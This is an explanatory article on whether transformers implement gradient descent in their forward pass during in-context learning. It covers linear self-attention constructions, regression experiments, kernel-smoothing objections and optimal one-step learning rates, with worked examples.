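# Whether transformers perform gradient descent in their forward pass when they learn from a prompt

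## In-context learning, linear regression and the three claims at issue

In-context learning is when a model gets better at a task by using examples in the prompt, without any change to its weights, the numbers set during training. The model is usually a transformer, the neural network architecture behind today's large language models. In a standard illustration from *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022), a language model is given the text "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →" and continues it with "dog". Only the two finished pairs indicate that the task is to translate French into English. Each finished pair is called a context example, and the last input, which still lacks its answer, is called the query.

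The term became common with Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), who introduced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They typically gave it between 10 and 100 examples of a task. They used "in-context learning" to mean a process inside the forward pass, the single run of computation that carries a prompt through the network's layers to an output. They say in a footnote that their terms are neutral on whether the model learns a new task from scratch or recognises patterns already seen in training. Recognition is quite plausible in the French example, since a model trained on some French may need the prompt only to pick out one familiar task among many.

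Machine learning systems usually learn from examples by gradient descent, which computes how the error depends on each weight and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. In-context learning cannot work that way on the transformer's own weights, because they do not change. According to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), only the hidden states change. These are the vectors of numbers that each layer passes to the next. The question of whether a transformer performs gradient descent in its forward pass is therefore whether those vectors go through the same arithmetic as gradient descent on a much smaller model that exists only while the transformer processes the prompt.

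### A prompt made of numbers

Language is a hard place to look for a learning algorithm, because nobody can write down the correct one for a task like continuing a list of French words. Linear regression is far better understood. A linear regression prompt might contain two context examples, (2, 6) and (−1, −3), and the query 4. The hidden rule multiplies by 3, so the answer is 12. In general, each input $x_i$ is a vector and each label is $y_i = W x_i$, where $W$ is an unknown matrix (a single row if the label is one number). Each prompt uses a new $W$.

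A small linear model fitted to the $N$ context examples of one prompt has the squared error

$$L(W) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert W x_i - y_i\rVert^2 .$$

This is the inner loss. It belongs to one prompt, and its variable is the small model's $W$. One step of gradient descent on it, with a step size $\eta$ known as the learning rate, changes $W$ by

$$\Delta W = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i - W x_i)\,x_i^{\top} .$$

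For the two-example prompt, starting from $W = 0$, the sum is 15 and the step is $7.5\,\eta$. A learning rate of 0.1 gives $W = 0.75$ and a prediction of 3 for the query, which is too low. A learning rate of 0.4 reaches the correct value, $W = 3$, in one step. With several input dimensions, a single step generally leaves some error because the same learning rate applies in every direction.

Ordinary least squares skips the steps and computes the minimum directly. With the inputs as the rows of a matrix $X$ and the labels in a vector $y$, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, write the solution as

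$$w^{*} = (X^{\top}X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^{\top}y ,$$

where $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary least squares and a positive $\lambda$ gives ridge regression, which also penalises large weights. If the prompt holds fewer examples than the input has dimensions, many weight vectors fit perfectly and the inverse for $\lambda = 0$ does not exist; the usual convention then takes the shortest vector that fits.

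Gradient descent that starts from zero, with a small enough learning rate and enough steps, converges to the same least-squares solution. This is the main difficulty in the subject, because a transformer whose predictions match least squares might have computed them by many gradient steps, by a matrix inversion, or by some other method, and we can't tell which from its low error. Least squares is itself an "in-context learner" by the usual definition, as *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) points out, because it takes in a list of examples and returns a prediction for the query.

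### Attention with and without the softmax

A transformer represents its prompt as a sequence of vectors called tokens. In text a token stands for a word or part of one. In a regression prompt one token $e_j$ can hold an input and its label side by side, with a zero where the query's label would go. The layers that move information between tokens use self-attention, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, made the core of the architecture. Three trained matrices turn every token into a query vector, a key and a value:

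$$q_j = W_Q e_j,\qquad k_j = W_K e_j,\qquad v_j = W_V e_j .$$

The shared word is unfortunate. Every token has a query vector, whereas the prompt has one query, its final input.

Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, describe what follows in three steps. The layer takes the dot product of one token's query vector with every key, which yields a score per key. The softmax function, $\exp(s_i)/\sum_m \exp(s_m)$ for scores $s$, sharpens these scores and makes them positive numbers that add up to one. The layer then uses them as coefficients in a weighted average of the values. With the keys and values as columns of matrices $K$ and $V$, and a further trained matrix $P$ that projects the result, the update is

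$$e_j \leftarrow e_j + P\,V\,\mathrm{softmax}(K^{\top}q_j) .$$

Practical transformers run several such heads in parallel and combine their results, and Vaswani and colleagues also divide the scores by the square root of the key dimension. The $e_j$ on the right-hand side is the residual connection, through which the layer adds a correction to the token rather than replacing it. Gradient descent also adds corrections to a running estimate, which is a first resemblance between the two. A full transformer layer also contains a small feed-forward network and a normalisation step.

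Linear self-attention is the same operation without the softmax:

$$e_j \leftarrow e_j + P\,V K^{\top} q_j .$$

The coefficients are now plain dot products, which can be negative and of any size. The name "linear" can mislead, because the layer multiplies the queries, keys and values together, and all three depend on the tokens. The output is linear in the query vector only when the keys and values are held fixed.

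Dropping the softmax also allows a regrouping that Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, used to connect attention with a much older idea. The product $V(K^{\top}q)$ equals $(VK^{\top})q$, and $VK^{\top}$ is a sum with one term per token:

$$V K^{\top} q = \Big(\sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}\Big)\,q .$$

The layer builds the matrix in brackets from the prompt, then applies it to the query vector. This matrix acts like a temporary weight matrix. In the early 1990s Schmidhuber proposed networks of this kind, in which a "slow" network, trained by gradient descent, sets the "fast weights" of another network as the input comes in. So a transformer with linear attention and frozen weights does, in effect, contain weights that change with the prompt.

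The gradient step on the inner loss is a sum of the same form, with the prediction error in place of the value and the input in place of the key. Schlag and colleagues had already come close to using this while working on the limits of memory. Keys of dimension $d$ allow at most $d$ associations without interference, and a rule that only adds cannot correct an old entry. They therefore changed the layer so that it first reads out what is stored under a key and then writes only the difference, scaled by a factor $\beta$. Leaving aside the function they apply to the keys, the stored matrix $M$ changes by $\beta\,(v - Mk)\,k^{\top}$, which is a gradient step on the squared error of one key-value pair. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023, first released in 2022) builds on this work and gives weights with which an ordinary linear self-attention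 layer, without this change, takes a gradient step on all the context examples at once.

### The regression test bed

Most experiments on the question descend from the set-up of Garg and colleagues. For each prompt they draw a fresh weight vector $w$ with 20 entries from a Gaussian distribution, draw the inputs from a Gaussian as well, and compute the labels as $w^{\top}x$ without noise. Their model is a small relative of GPT-2 with 12 layers, 8 attention heads and 9.5 million weights. They train it from scratch for 500,000 steps on batches of 64 such prompts, and it never sees any text. The quantity that training minimises is the outer loss, here in the simple form that von Oswald and colleagues use:

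$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\,\lVert \hat{y}_{\theta}(\text{prompt}_\tau) - y_{\tau}\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the transformer's own weights, $\tau$ for a randomly drawn regression task and $y_\tau$ for the true label of its query. (Garg and colleagues average the error over every position in the prompt, not just the last.) Ordinary gradient-based training adjusts $\theta$ across millions of prompts. Whether anything adjusts a $W$ within a single prompt is the open question.

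Garg and colleagues report the squared error divided by the dimension, so always predicting zero would give an error of about 1. The transformer's error is 0.02 after 20 context examples, when least squares becomes exact, and 0.0006 after 40. With fewer than 20 examples, the examples do not fully determine $w$, and the model's predictions stay close to the best available guess, which uses only the part of $w$ that the examples do determine.

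Garg and colleagues checked whether the model could have memorised weight vectors from training. Training exposes the model to 32 million of them, and using the best of these for a new prompt would still leave an error of around 0.2. They also trained a model on prompts from only 10,000 distinct vectors. The best of these would leave an error of at least 0.5, but the model's error was about as low as the original model's. Recalling stored vectors cannot produce errors this low, so the trained transformer must compute something from the context examples, though the errors do not show what it computes.

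Later work has also questioned how general that computation is. In *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024) trained more than 30 small transformers on the simplest case, functions of the form $ax + b$. They distinguish two senses of learning a function: predicting it well on prompts like those in training, and working out $a$ and $b$ from the data. Their models learn in the first sense. When coefficients are drawn at the training scale, the average squared error of a model with 12 layers and 8 heads rounds to zero. When coefficients are ten times as large, its error is 73.5, while always answering zero would give an error of about 199. This is hard to reconcile with a textbook algorithm. If every label in a prompt is multiplied by ten, least squares and gradient descent from zero both multiply their predictions by ten, so their error relative to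 the size of the labels doesn't change. The model's relative error rises from almost nothing to more than a third. Naim and colleagues attribute the failure to "boundary values", limits near the largest and smallest outputs seen in training, which the predictions do not cross.

The result concerns softmax attention and cannot settle what a linear layer does, but it is not isolated. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) reports that a 12-layer transformer trained on least squares problems is brittle on unfamiliar label distributions, while gradient descent is not. Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, likewise reject the inference that a model which matches an algorithm's performance must be running that algorithm. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), in its survey of this dispute,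 calls the theory unsettled even for the function classes on which in-context learning reportedly succeeds. Researchers still use the test bed. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (November 2026) uses a version that draws its training prompts from a fixed pool of weight vectors, so a solution that memorises the pool competes with one that performs ridge regression on the context.

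### Three claims

Von Oswald and colleagues hypothesize that when transformers train on auto-regressive tasks (predicting the next item of a sequence), their in-context learning "is implemented by gradient-based optimization" of an inner loss built from the context, all within the forward pass. The hypothesis is broad enough to include language models, which train on this kind of task. But the paper also warns that its findings on linear attention probably "only explain a limited part of a complex process", and that gradient descent may be one of many mechanisms. Readers can easily miss how much these caveats narrow the hypothesis. *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that its writer expected the paper to explain how GPT learns from a few examples, and blames the abstract for that expectation. The debate involves at least three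 separate claims.

The weakest claim is that some setting of the weights makes a transformer perform gradient descent on the inner loss. It can be proved by writing down such weights. Akyürek and colleagues did this too, with a more elaborate design that needs several layers for a step on one example. They also gave a second design that updates a ridge regression solution one example at a time, so the architecture can express at least two different algorithms. They describe their results as bounds on what suffices to implement "(though not necessarily learn)" each algorithm. Naim and colleagues find such proofs unsurprising, given an earlier result that transformers with linear attention can in principle carry out any computation. This undersells the proofs a little, because such general results tend to assume very deep networks or extreme numerical precision, whereas the construction of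 von Oswald and colleagues needs one layer and one head.

A stronger claim is that training on regression prompts finds such weights. This claim is about regression-trained transformers, which have seen only regression examples, and it has to be tested by experiment. A low outer loss is not enough to establish it, for the reasons above. Establishing it requires comparing the trained weights with the constructed ones, or comparing predictions under conditions where rival algorithms disagree.

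Most readers come to the subject for the claim that pretrained language models, which are transformers trained to predict the next token of natural text, also learn from prompts by gradient descent. Their training text is not arranged as pairs of inputs and labels, and nobody chose it to reward regression. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that results on constructed or regression-trained weights offer little support for this claim. They group the two kinds of result together, which somewhat understates the training experiments, since a solution that optimisation reaches unaided is better evidence than one worked out by hand. They also state the claim about language models in its strongest form, as an equivalence that must hold for any pretrained transformer and any well-defined task. A single clear exception would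 refute that equivalence, but not the weaker claim that some language models, on some tasks, compute something close to a gradient step.

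## How one linear attention layer performs one gradient step

Gradient descent changes a model's weights, but a transformer's forward pass changes only the tokens, which in a regression prompt are the data. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore first rewrite the gradient step as a change to the labels.

### A gradient step as a change to the labels

Suppose that one step on the inner loss takes the small linear model from $W$ to $W+\Delta W$. Its error on a context example is then $(W+\Delta W)x_i - y_i$. Moving the new term next to the label gives

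$$L(W+\Delta W)=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert W x_i-(y_i-\Delta W x_i)\rVert^2 .$$

The right-hand side is the inner loss of the old model on new labels. An algorithm can therefore either replace $W$ with $W+\Delta W$ or keep $W$ and subtract $\Delta W x_i$ from each label, and both give the same errors. If $W$ is zero, the new labels are the residuals, which are each label minus the updated model's prediction.

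This regrouping needs a linear model, because otherwise the prediction does not split into an old part and a new part. But it suits transformers well because, as *no convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation* points out, every layer updates its tokens anyway, so the transformer does not have to keep track of the small model's weights.

### Multiplying out the layer

Proposition 1 of von Oswald and colleagues states that one head of linear self-attention can make this subtraction on all tokens at once. Each token $e_i$ stacks an input $x_i$ on top of its label $y_i$. In blocks that match these two parts, the weights are

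$$W_K=W_Q=\begin{pmatrix} I & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_V=\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0\\ W_0 & -I\end{pmatrix},\qquad P=\frac{\eta}{N}\,I .$$

Here $W_0$ is the small model before the step. It sits inside the transformer's own weights, so every prompt starts from the same $W_0$.

The key and query matrices keep the input and erase the label. The value matrix erases the input and writes the small model's prediction error into the label's place:

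$$k_i=\begin{pmatrix}x_i\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad q_j=\begin{pmatrix}x_j\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad v_i=\begin{pmatrix}0\\W_0x_i-y_i\end{pmatrix}.$$

The score between tokens $i$ and $j$ is the dot product of their inputs, $x_i^{\top}x_j$. The layer multiplies each value by its score, adds up the results and applies $P$, so the amount it adds to token $j$ is

$$P\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\,k_i^{\top}q_j=\begin{pmatrix}0\\ \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(W_0x_i-y_i)\,x_i^{\top}x_j\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0\\-\Delta W\,x_j\end{pmatrix}.$$

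The last equality is the formula for the gradient step with its sign reversed. The layer changes the token from $(x_j,\,y_j)$ to $(x_j,\,y_j-\Delta W x_j)$, which is the label change derived above. This construction is exact for any context examples and takes one layer, while the design by Akyürek and colleagues needs several.

### A prompt with two context examples

Take the context examples $x_1=(1,0)$ with $y_1=2$ and $x_2=(0,1)$ with $y_2=-1$, and the query $(1,1)$. The hidden rule is $W=(2,-1)$, so the correct answer is 1. Let $W_0=0$ and $\eta=1$.

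Gradient descent computes

$$\Delta W=\tfrac12\big(2\cdot(1,0)-1\cdot(0,1)\big)=(1,\,-0.5)$$

and predicts $1-0.5=0.5$ for the query.

If the attention layer computes the scores first, it never forms this matrix. The label entries of the two value vectors are $-2$ and $1$. The query's input has a dot product of 1 with each context input, so the weighted sum is $-2+1=-1$, and multiplying by $\eta/N=\tfrac12$ gives $-0.5$. Reversing the sign again gives a prediction of 0.5. The same layer also updates the context tokens. The first input has a dot product of 1 with itself and 0 with the second, so its label changes by $\tfrac12\cdot(-2)=-1$.

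| Token | Input | Label before | Label after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First context example | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| Second context example | (0, 1) | −1 | −0.5 |
| Query | (1, 1) | 0 | −0.5 |

The inner loss falls from 1.25 to 0.3125, computed with either the new weights and old labels or the old weights and new labels. A learning rate of 2 would have brought both context labels to zero and the prediction to exactly 1, because the inputs in this particular prompt are perpendicular and equally long.

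### The sign flip and the query's own token

The query's answer has a minus sign because the layer subtracts predictions from labels. For a context example, this leaves the residual. The query has no label, so only the negative of the prediction is left. In general, the query's label slot starts at $-W_0x_{\text{query}}$, and the layer changes it to $-(W_0+\Delta W)x_{\text{query}}$. The final projection that transformers usually have can multiply this by $-1$ to give the updated model's prediction.

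Reversing the sign of $P$ would make the query's answer positive, which works in a single layer. But the context labels would become $y_i+\Delta W x_i$ instead of residuals, so a second layer would start from the wrong data.

The sum over tokens in the derivation also stops at $N$, whereas ordinary self-attention would include the query's own token. With the slot at $-W_0x_{\text{query}}$, that token's value would be $2W_0x_{\text{query}}$, and the layer would add a term proportional to $W_0x_{\text{query}}\lVert x_{\text{query}}\rVert^2$. This term corresponds to no labelled example and makes the prediction non-linear in the query. One remedy is to leave the query out of the keys and values. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) does this with a mask, a matrix that sets the query's contribution to zero.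 The other remedy is to take $W_0=0$. The slot and the query's value are then both zero, and unmodified linear self-attention gives the right answer. This works only for the first layer, because afterwards the slot holds a prediction.

Regression prompts put a zero in the query's label slot, which corresponds to starting gradient descent from $W_0 = 0$. To start from any other $W_0$, some earlier part of the network has to write $-W_0x_{\text{query}}$ there. Linear self-attention can't do this, because everything it adds to a token is a product of three token entries. *In-Context Learning of a Linear Transformer Block* (Zhang, Wu and Bartlett, 2024) proves that when the hidden weight vectors scatter around a mean other than zero, linear attention alone keeps an error that no choice of its weights removes. If a linear feed-forward component follows the attention, the best such block effectively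 performs one gradient step from a learned starting point.

### Which weights the construction fixes

Writing the layer out in its trained matrices shows how much freedom remains:

$$e_j\leftarrow e_j+P\,W_V\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N}e_ie_i^{\top}\Big)W_K^{\top}W_Q\,e_j .$$

The four matrices enter only through the products $PW_V$ and $W_K^{\top}W_Q$. Rotating all keys and query vectors by the same angle changes both $W_K$ and $W_Q$ but none of the scores, so the layer computes the same function. Multiplying one product by a number $s$ and dividing the other by $s$ has no effect either, and so the factor $\eta/N$ can sit in either product. (The main text of von Oswald and colleagues prints the second product without the transpose, which their appendix restores.)

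So a trained layer can implement the construction exactly even if none of its four matrices resembles the ones above. Comparing the layer with the construction requires comparing the matrix products, after correcting for scale. Ahn and colleagues avoid part of the problem by treating the two products as the layer's parameters, and they state their optimal solution only up to rescaling.

In a single layer that starts from zero, even more entries of the weight matrices can take any value without changing a prediction. The prediction is read only from the query's label slot, so the upper rows of $PW_V$, which would alter the inputs, do not affect it. The last column of $W_K^{\top}W_Q$ has no effect either, because it multiplies the zero in that slot.

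### Gradient descent or a weighted sum of labels

With $W_0=0$, the whole prediction fits on one line, which *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention* (2023) also gives, with $N$ absorbed into the learning rate:

$$\hat y=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i\,\big(x_i^{\top}x_{\text{query}}\big).$$

This formula can also be read as a sum of the context labels, each weighted by how similar its input is to the query, with no reference to gradient descent. Statisticians call this kernel smoothing, where the kernel is the measure of similarity. Von Oswald and colleagues raise this point in an appendix and cite work on kernel smoothing by Nadaraya and Watson from 1964.

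Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, show that a linear layer trained by gradient descent gives the same output as its initial weights plus softmax-free attention over all its training inputs, with the error signals as values. They say none of this mathematics is new and trace it to 1964 work on the perceptron, an early neural network. *no convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation* similarly argues that one gradient step on a linear model is a linear transform, so representing it as a linear attention layer is "almost a given".

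That last argument is slightly overstated, because the layer builds a new matrix for each prompt, which a fixed linear transform cannot do. But the objection is right about the first step. Gradient descent compares predictions with labels, and a model with zero weights predicts zero for every input, so its error $y_i-W_0x_i$ is just the label $y_i$.

The usual Nadaraya–Watson estimator divides by the total similarity, so its prediction is an average of the labels. *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2024) proves that softmax attention is exactly this estimator, with an exponential measure of similarity. Linear attention skips the division, so "smoothing" is not quite the right name for it. In the two-example prompt, the gradient step and the Nadaraya–Watson estimator both predict 0.5 for the query $(1,1)$. For the query $(2,2)$, whose true label is 2, the gradient step's prediction doubles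 to 1, as a linear model's should, while the average is still 0.5.

A single step is also a poor approximation of regression. *Test-time regression* (2025), which treats many kinds of sequence layer as regression on the context, finds that linear attention fails to capture correlations between tokens. If the first context example appears three times and the second once, the step with $\eta=1$ gives $\Delta W=(1.5,\,-0.25)$ and predicts 1.25. Least squares still predicts 1, because the repeated examples add no information.

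One gradient step from zero also isn't enough to identify the loss. *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* proves that one such step on a squared loss with a linear model is equivalent to linear attention. According to *Linearizing Vision Transformer with Test-Time Training* (2026), an inner-product loss, which only rewards predictions for pointing in the same direction as the labels, also yields linear attention, because the two losses have the same gradient at zero. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proves a related result for classification, in which attention with a kernel in place of the dot product performs one gradient step on the cross-entropy loss. This proof also assumes a start from zero, where the model gives all classes the same probability and the error is each label minus a constant.

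The most recent version of the objection comes from test-time training layers, which are designed to do gradient descent. Each layer contains a small inner model and updates it by gradient steps as the sequence comes in, so that it learns to map keys to values. In *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) retrained such models with the sign of every inner step reversed, so that each step made the inner fit worse. Performance barely changed. A language model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, went from 16.43 to 16.19, and an image classifier's accuracy went from 79.34% to 79.61%. They explain that the learned value projection absorbs the sign change, and conclude that these layers are a form of linear attention.

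This is a good warning against inferring an optimiser from a formula that looks like one, but it applies less to regression prompts. In the layers that Liu and colleagues studied, training chooses both the keys and the values, so nothing outside the network determines what the inner model ought to fit. A regression prompt supplies the labels, so we can check that the construction's step lowers the loss on them. Liu and colleagues also define linear attention broadly enough to include many steps of ordinary, error-correcting gradient descent, because they allow values that depend on the inner model's current state.

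Von Oswald and colleagues reply that the kernel-smoothing view is limited and comes from looking at only one layer. A second layer receives the residuals in place of the original labels. In the two-example prompt, the residuals are 1 and −0.5, and a second layer with the same weights, again with the query masked, adds 0.25 to the first layer's prediction of 0.5. A third layer brings the prediction to 0.875, and further layers move it closer to the correct answer of 1. A single pass of smoothing over the original labels would stay at 0.5, while steps on the inner-product loss, whose gradient never changes, would give 0.5, 1, 1.5 and so on without end.

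The reply succeeds for stacked layers but not for a single layer. For one layer that starts from zero, "a gradient step" and "a similarity-weighted sum of labels" describe the same function, so no test of its outputs can distinguish between them.

The number of gradient steps affects performance in practice. *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* compares ways of updating the inner model in language models with 125 million weights. One version computes every gradient at the starting weights, which amounts to a single step. Updating the weights every 16 tokens and computing the next gradients at the updated weights lowered the perplexity from 14.05 to 12.35, the largest gain of any change tested. Liu and colleagues found that extra inner steps made performance worse, but they added the steps to models already trained without them.

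### What the construction assumes

Besides the zero start or the masked query, Proposition 1 rests on four conditions.

- Each token holds an input together with its label. Every term of the gradient step multiplies a label, its input and the query's input, and the layer has exactly three factors to offer: a value, a key and a query vector. The value and key in each term come from the same token, so $y_i$ and $x_i$ have to be in that token together. Hagiwara (2025), in *An extension of linear self-attention for in-context learning*, treats this as a weakness of the layer, which always multiplies three copies of its input and so needs a specially designed prompt format.

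- There is no softmax. The gradient step needs the dot products themselves as scores, signs and sizes included.

- The inner loss is the squared error. Its gradient contains $W_0x_i-y_i$, which the matrix $W_V$ can compute. For the absolute error the layer would need the sign of that difference, and no matrix can supply it. A commenter in the Alignment Forum discussion *paper transformers learn in context by gradient descent* objects for this reason to calling the network an optimiser, since nobody could redirect it to another loss.

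- The step size is tied to the number of context examples. The weights contain $\eta/N$, and they do not change when a prompt is longer. If the two-example prompt lists both examples twice, the layer still divides by 2 and its prediction doubles from 0.5 to 1. If it lists them four times, the prediction is 2, which is as far from the truth as 0. Ahn and colleagues avoid this by dividing by the number of examples in the layer itself, outside the trained weights. The learning rate $\eta$ is also the same for every prompt, whereas the modified layer of Schlag and colleagues learns to compute learning rates that change as the sequence comes in.

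## What training finds in a single layer

Weights that perform a gradient step exist, but training might not find them. To test this, Von Oswald and colleagues trained one linear self-attention layer from small random weights on regression prompts and compared the result with their construction. Each prompt has 10 context examples, and each input has 10 entries drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. As in the test bed of Garg and colleagues, the labels are noiseless and come from a weight vector, here called the "teacher", that is drawn from a Gaussian for each prompt. Training uses Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, on batches of 2,048 new prompts, so no task repeats.

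The comparison layer has the constructed weights with $W_0=0$. Its only free parameter is the learning rate $\eta$, which was chosen by searching for the value with the lowest loss on 10,000 tasks.

### Four comparisons with a gradient step

Von Oswald and colleagues gave the trained and constructed layers 10,000 new validation tasks and measured the difference between their predictions. They also compared the layers' sensitivities, the derivatives of each prediction with respect to the query input. Because the prediction is linear in the query, the sensitivity is the weight vector of the small model that the layer has implicitly fitted to the prompt. In the constructed layer, this vector is $\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i$. By the end of training, the two layers' vectors pointed in almost exactly the same direction, and their losses were the same.

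To check whether the similar predictions came from similar weights, they also averaged the weights of the two layers. They first divided the trained $W_K^{\top}W_Q$ by the mean of its diagonal and multiplied $PW_V$ by the same number, to correct for the arbitrary scale of the matrix products. The averaged layer had the same loss as the trained and constructed layers. This adds little evidence in so small a layer. With more than one input dimension, two linear self-attention layers that make the same predictions on every possible prompt must also have the same weights, up to that one scale, in all the entries that affect the prediction.

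A more informative test makes the inputs or the teachers larger or smaller than in training. The trained layer's loss still follows that of the gradient step, including where both do badly. If all inputs double, for example, the correct answer doubles too. But a gradient step with a fixed learning rate multiplies a label, an input and the query's input, each of which has doubled, so its prediction becomes eight times as large. Least squares would handle this prompt well, so the shared failure is good evidence that the layer has not learned to do least squares. The two layers also matched on inputs from normal, exponential and Laplace distributions, none of which occurred in training.

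Finally, they applied the trained layer repeatedly, although they had applied it only once per prompt during training. Both the layer and gradient descent quickly diverged. This is expected, because the step size was tuned for a single step, and repeated steps diverge on any prompt where the learning rate times the largest eigenvalue of the data matrix exceeds 2. After they multiplied every update by 0.75, both methods lowered the loss steadily and identically over 50 steps.

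The match depends on having enough training tasks. In a further experiment, von Oswald and colleagues trained the layer repeatedly on a fixed set of 128, 512, 2,048 or 8,192 tasks. With very few tasks it failed to align with the gradient step on any of the measures, while above about 2,048 the alignment was almost perfect. They consider this a small number and attribute the result to the layer's strong built-in tendency towards gradient descent. A simpler explanation is that the relevant block of $W_K^{\top}W_Q$ has 100 entries, so 128 query labels are barely enough to determine them. *Spin glass model of in-context learning* (2024) also compares the number of tasks with the square of the dimension, and finds the diagonal matrix of the optimal solution when the number of tasks is large relative to that square. *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks in-Context* adds that chance variation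 in a finite training set acts as implicit regularisation.

### The best that one step can do

How good is the solution that the layer finds? For Gaussian data we can calculate this exactly. Let the inputs and the teacher $w$ have independent standard Gaussian entries in $d$ dimensions, let the prompt hold $n$ examples, and write $S=\frac1n\sum_i x_i x_i^{\top}$ for its data matrix. Since $y_i=w^{\top}x_i$, one step from zero gives the weight vector $\eta S w$. Its expected squared error on a new query is

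$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert w-\eta S w\rVert^2 = d-2\eta\,\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{tr}\,S+\eta^2\,\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{tr}\,S^2 .$$

The average of $S$ is the identity matrix, so its expected trace is $d$. If $S$ always equalled its average, the trace of $S^2$ would also be $d$. But $S$ varies from prompt to prompt, and for Gaussian inputs this raises the average of $S^2$ to $\frac{n+d+1}{n}I$. The error is therefore

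$$d\left(1-2\eta+\eta^2\,\frac{n+d+1}{n}\right),$$

and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\eta^{*}=\frac{n}{n+d+1},\qquad \text{remaining error}=\frac{d(d+1)}{n+d+1}.$$

Ahn and colleagues also derive this step for such data. With 20 examples in 5 dimensions, the best learning rate is 0.77 and the remaining error is 1.15. Always answering zero gives an error of 5, and least squares gives no error, since five examples determine $w$. The single step would need a prompt of 594 examples to reduce the error to 1 per cent of its starting value.

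The experiments above used 10 examples in 10 dimensions. Compared with always answering zero, the best gradient descent step in that setting leaves 52 per cent of the error for Gaussian inputs and 49 per cent for uniform inputs. The trained layer matches gradient descent almost perfectly, so it also removes only about half of the error, while least squares removes all of it.

Noise in the labels changes little. In *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023) add Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to the labels, which makes ridge regression with $\lambda=\sigma^2$ the best possible predictor. They prove that every setting of the weights that minimises the outer loss still makes the layer take one gradient step from zero. In the notation used here, their formula gives a learning rate of $n/(n+d+1+\sigma^2)$, so noise of variance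 1 lowers the rate from 0.77 to 0.74 in the 20-example case.

Their proof also shows why the layer learns only one gradient step. Ridge regression needs the inverse of a matrix built from the prompt's inputs, but the weight vector that a linear layer implicitly fits can only be a linear or quadratic function of those inputs. They rewrite the outer loss as a constant plus the average squared distance between this vector and the ridge solution. They then replace the ridge solution with a multiple of $\sum_i y_i x_i$ and show that the loss changes only by another constant, because rotating all the inputs or flipping the sign of all the labels does not change the distribution of prompts. For a layer this limited, training to match ridge regression is therefore equivalent to training to match one gradient step.

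### Inputs with unequal variances

If the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, a single learning rate is a poor compromise. A preconditioner is a matrix that multiplies the gradient so that the step is longer in some directions and shorter in others. Theorem 1 of Ahn and colleagues concerns Gaussian inputs whose covariance matrix has eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_d$, with standard Gaussian teachers as before. They prove that the outer loss is lowest when the layer takes one preconditioned step from zero, with a preconditioner that has the same eigenvectors as the covariance and the eigenvalues

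$$a_i=\frac{1}{\frac{n+1}{n}\lambda_i+\frac1n\sum_k\lambda_k}.$$

This multiplier approaches $1/\lambda_i$, the inverse of the covariance, with very long prompts and is smaller with short ones. For example, with ten context examples and two directions with variances 1 and 0.25, the denominators are $1.1+0.125=1.225$ and $0.275+0.125=0.4$. The multipliers are therefore 0.82 and 2.5, whereas the inverse covariance would give 1 and 4.

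If $g_i$ is the denominator above, the expected error for any multipliers $a_i$ is $\sum_i\lambda_i\,(1-2a_i\lambda_i+a_i^2\lambda_i g_i)$. The following comparison uses this formula to show how much the shrinkage reduces this error.

| Step from zero | Multiplier, variance 1 | Multiplier, variance 0.25 | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (always answer zero) | 0 | 0 | 1.25 |
| One learning rate for both directions | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
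| Inverse covariance | 1 | 4 | 0.38 |
| Theorem 1 | 0.82 | 2.5 | 0.28 |

The inverse covariance does worse than no preconditioning. Ten examples give only a rough estimate of how the inputs vary, and a multiplier of 4 enlarges the sampling noise in the weak direction along with the signal. Part of that noise comes from the strong direction, because the two coordinates are correlated by chance in a short prompt. This is why the formula includes the sum of all the variances, and why it reduces the multiplier to 62 per cent of its inverse-covariance value in the weak direction but only to 82 per cent in the strong one. Ahn and colleagues interpret the sum as a regulariser, which grows as prompts get shorter or inputs more variable.

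The preconditioner is part of the transformer's weights, so it is the same for every prompt. It corrects for the typical distribution of the training inputs, while least squares uses the inputs in the prompt.

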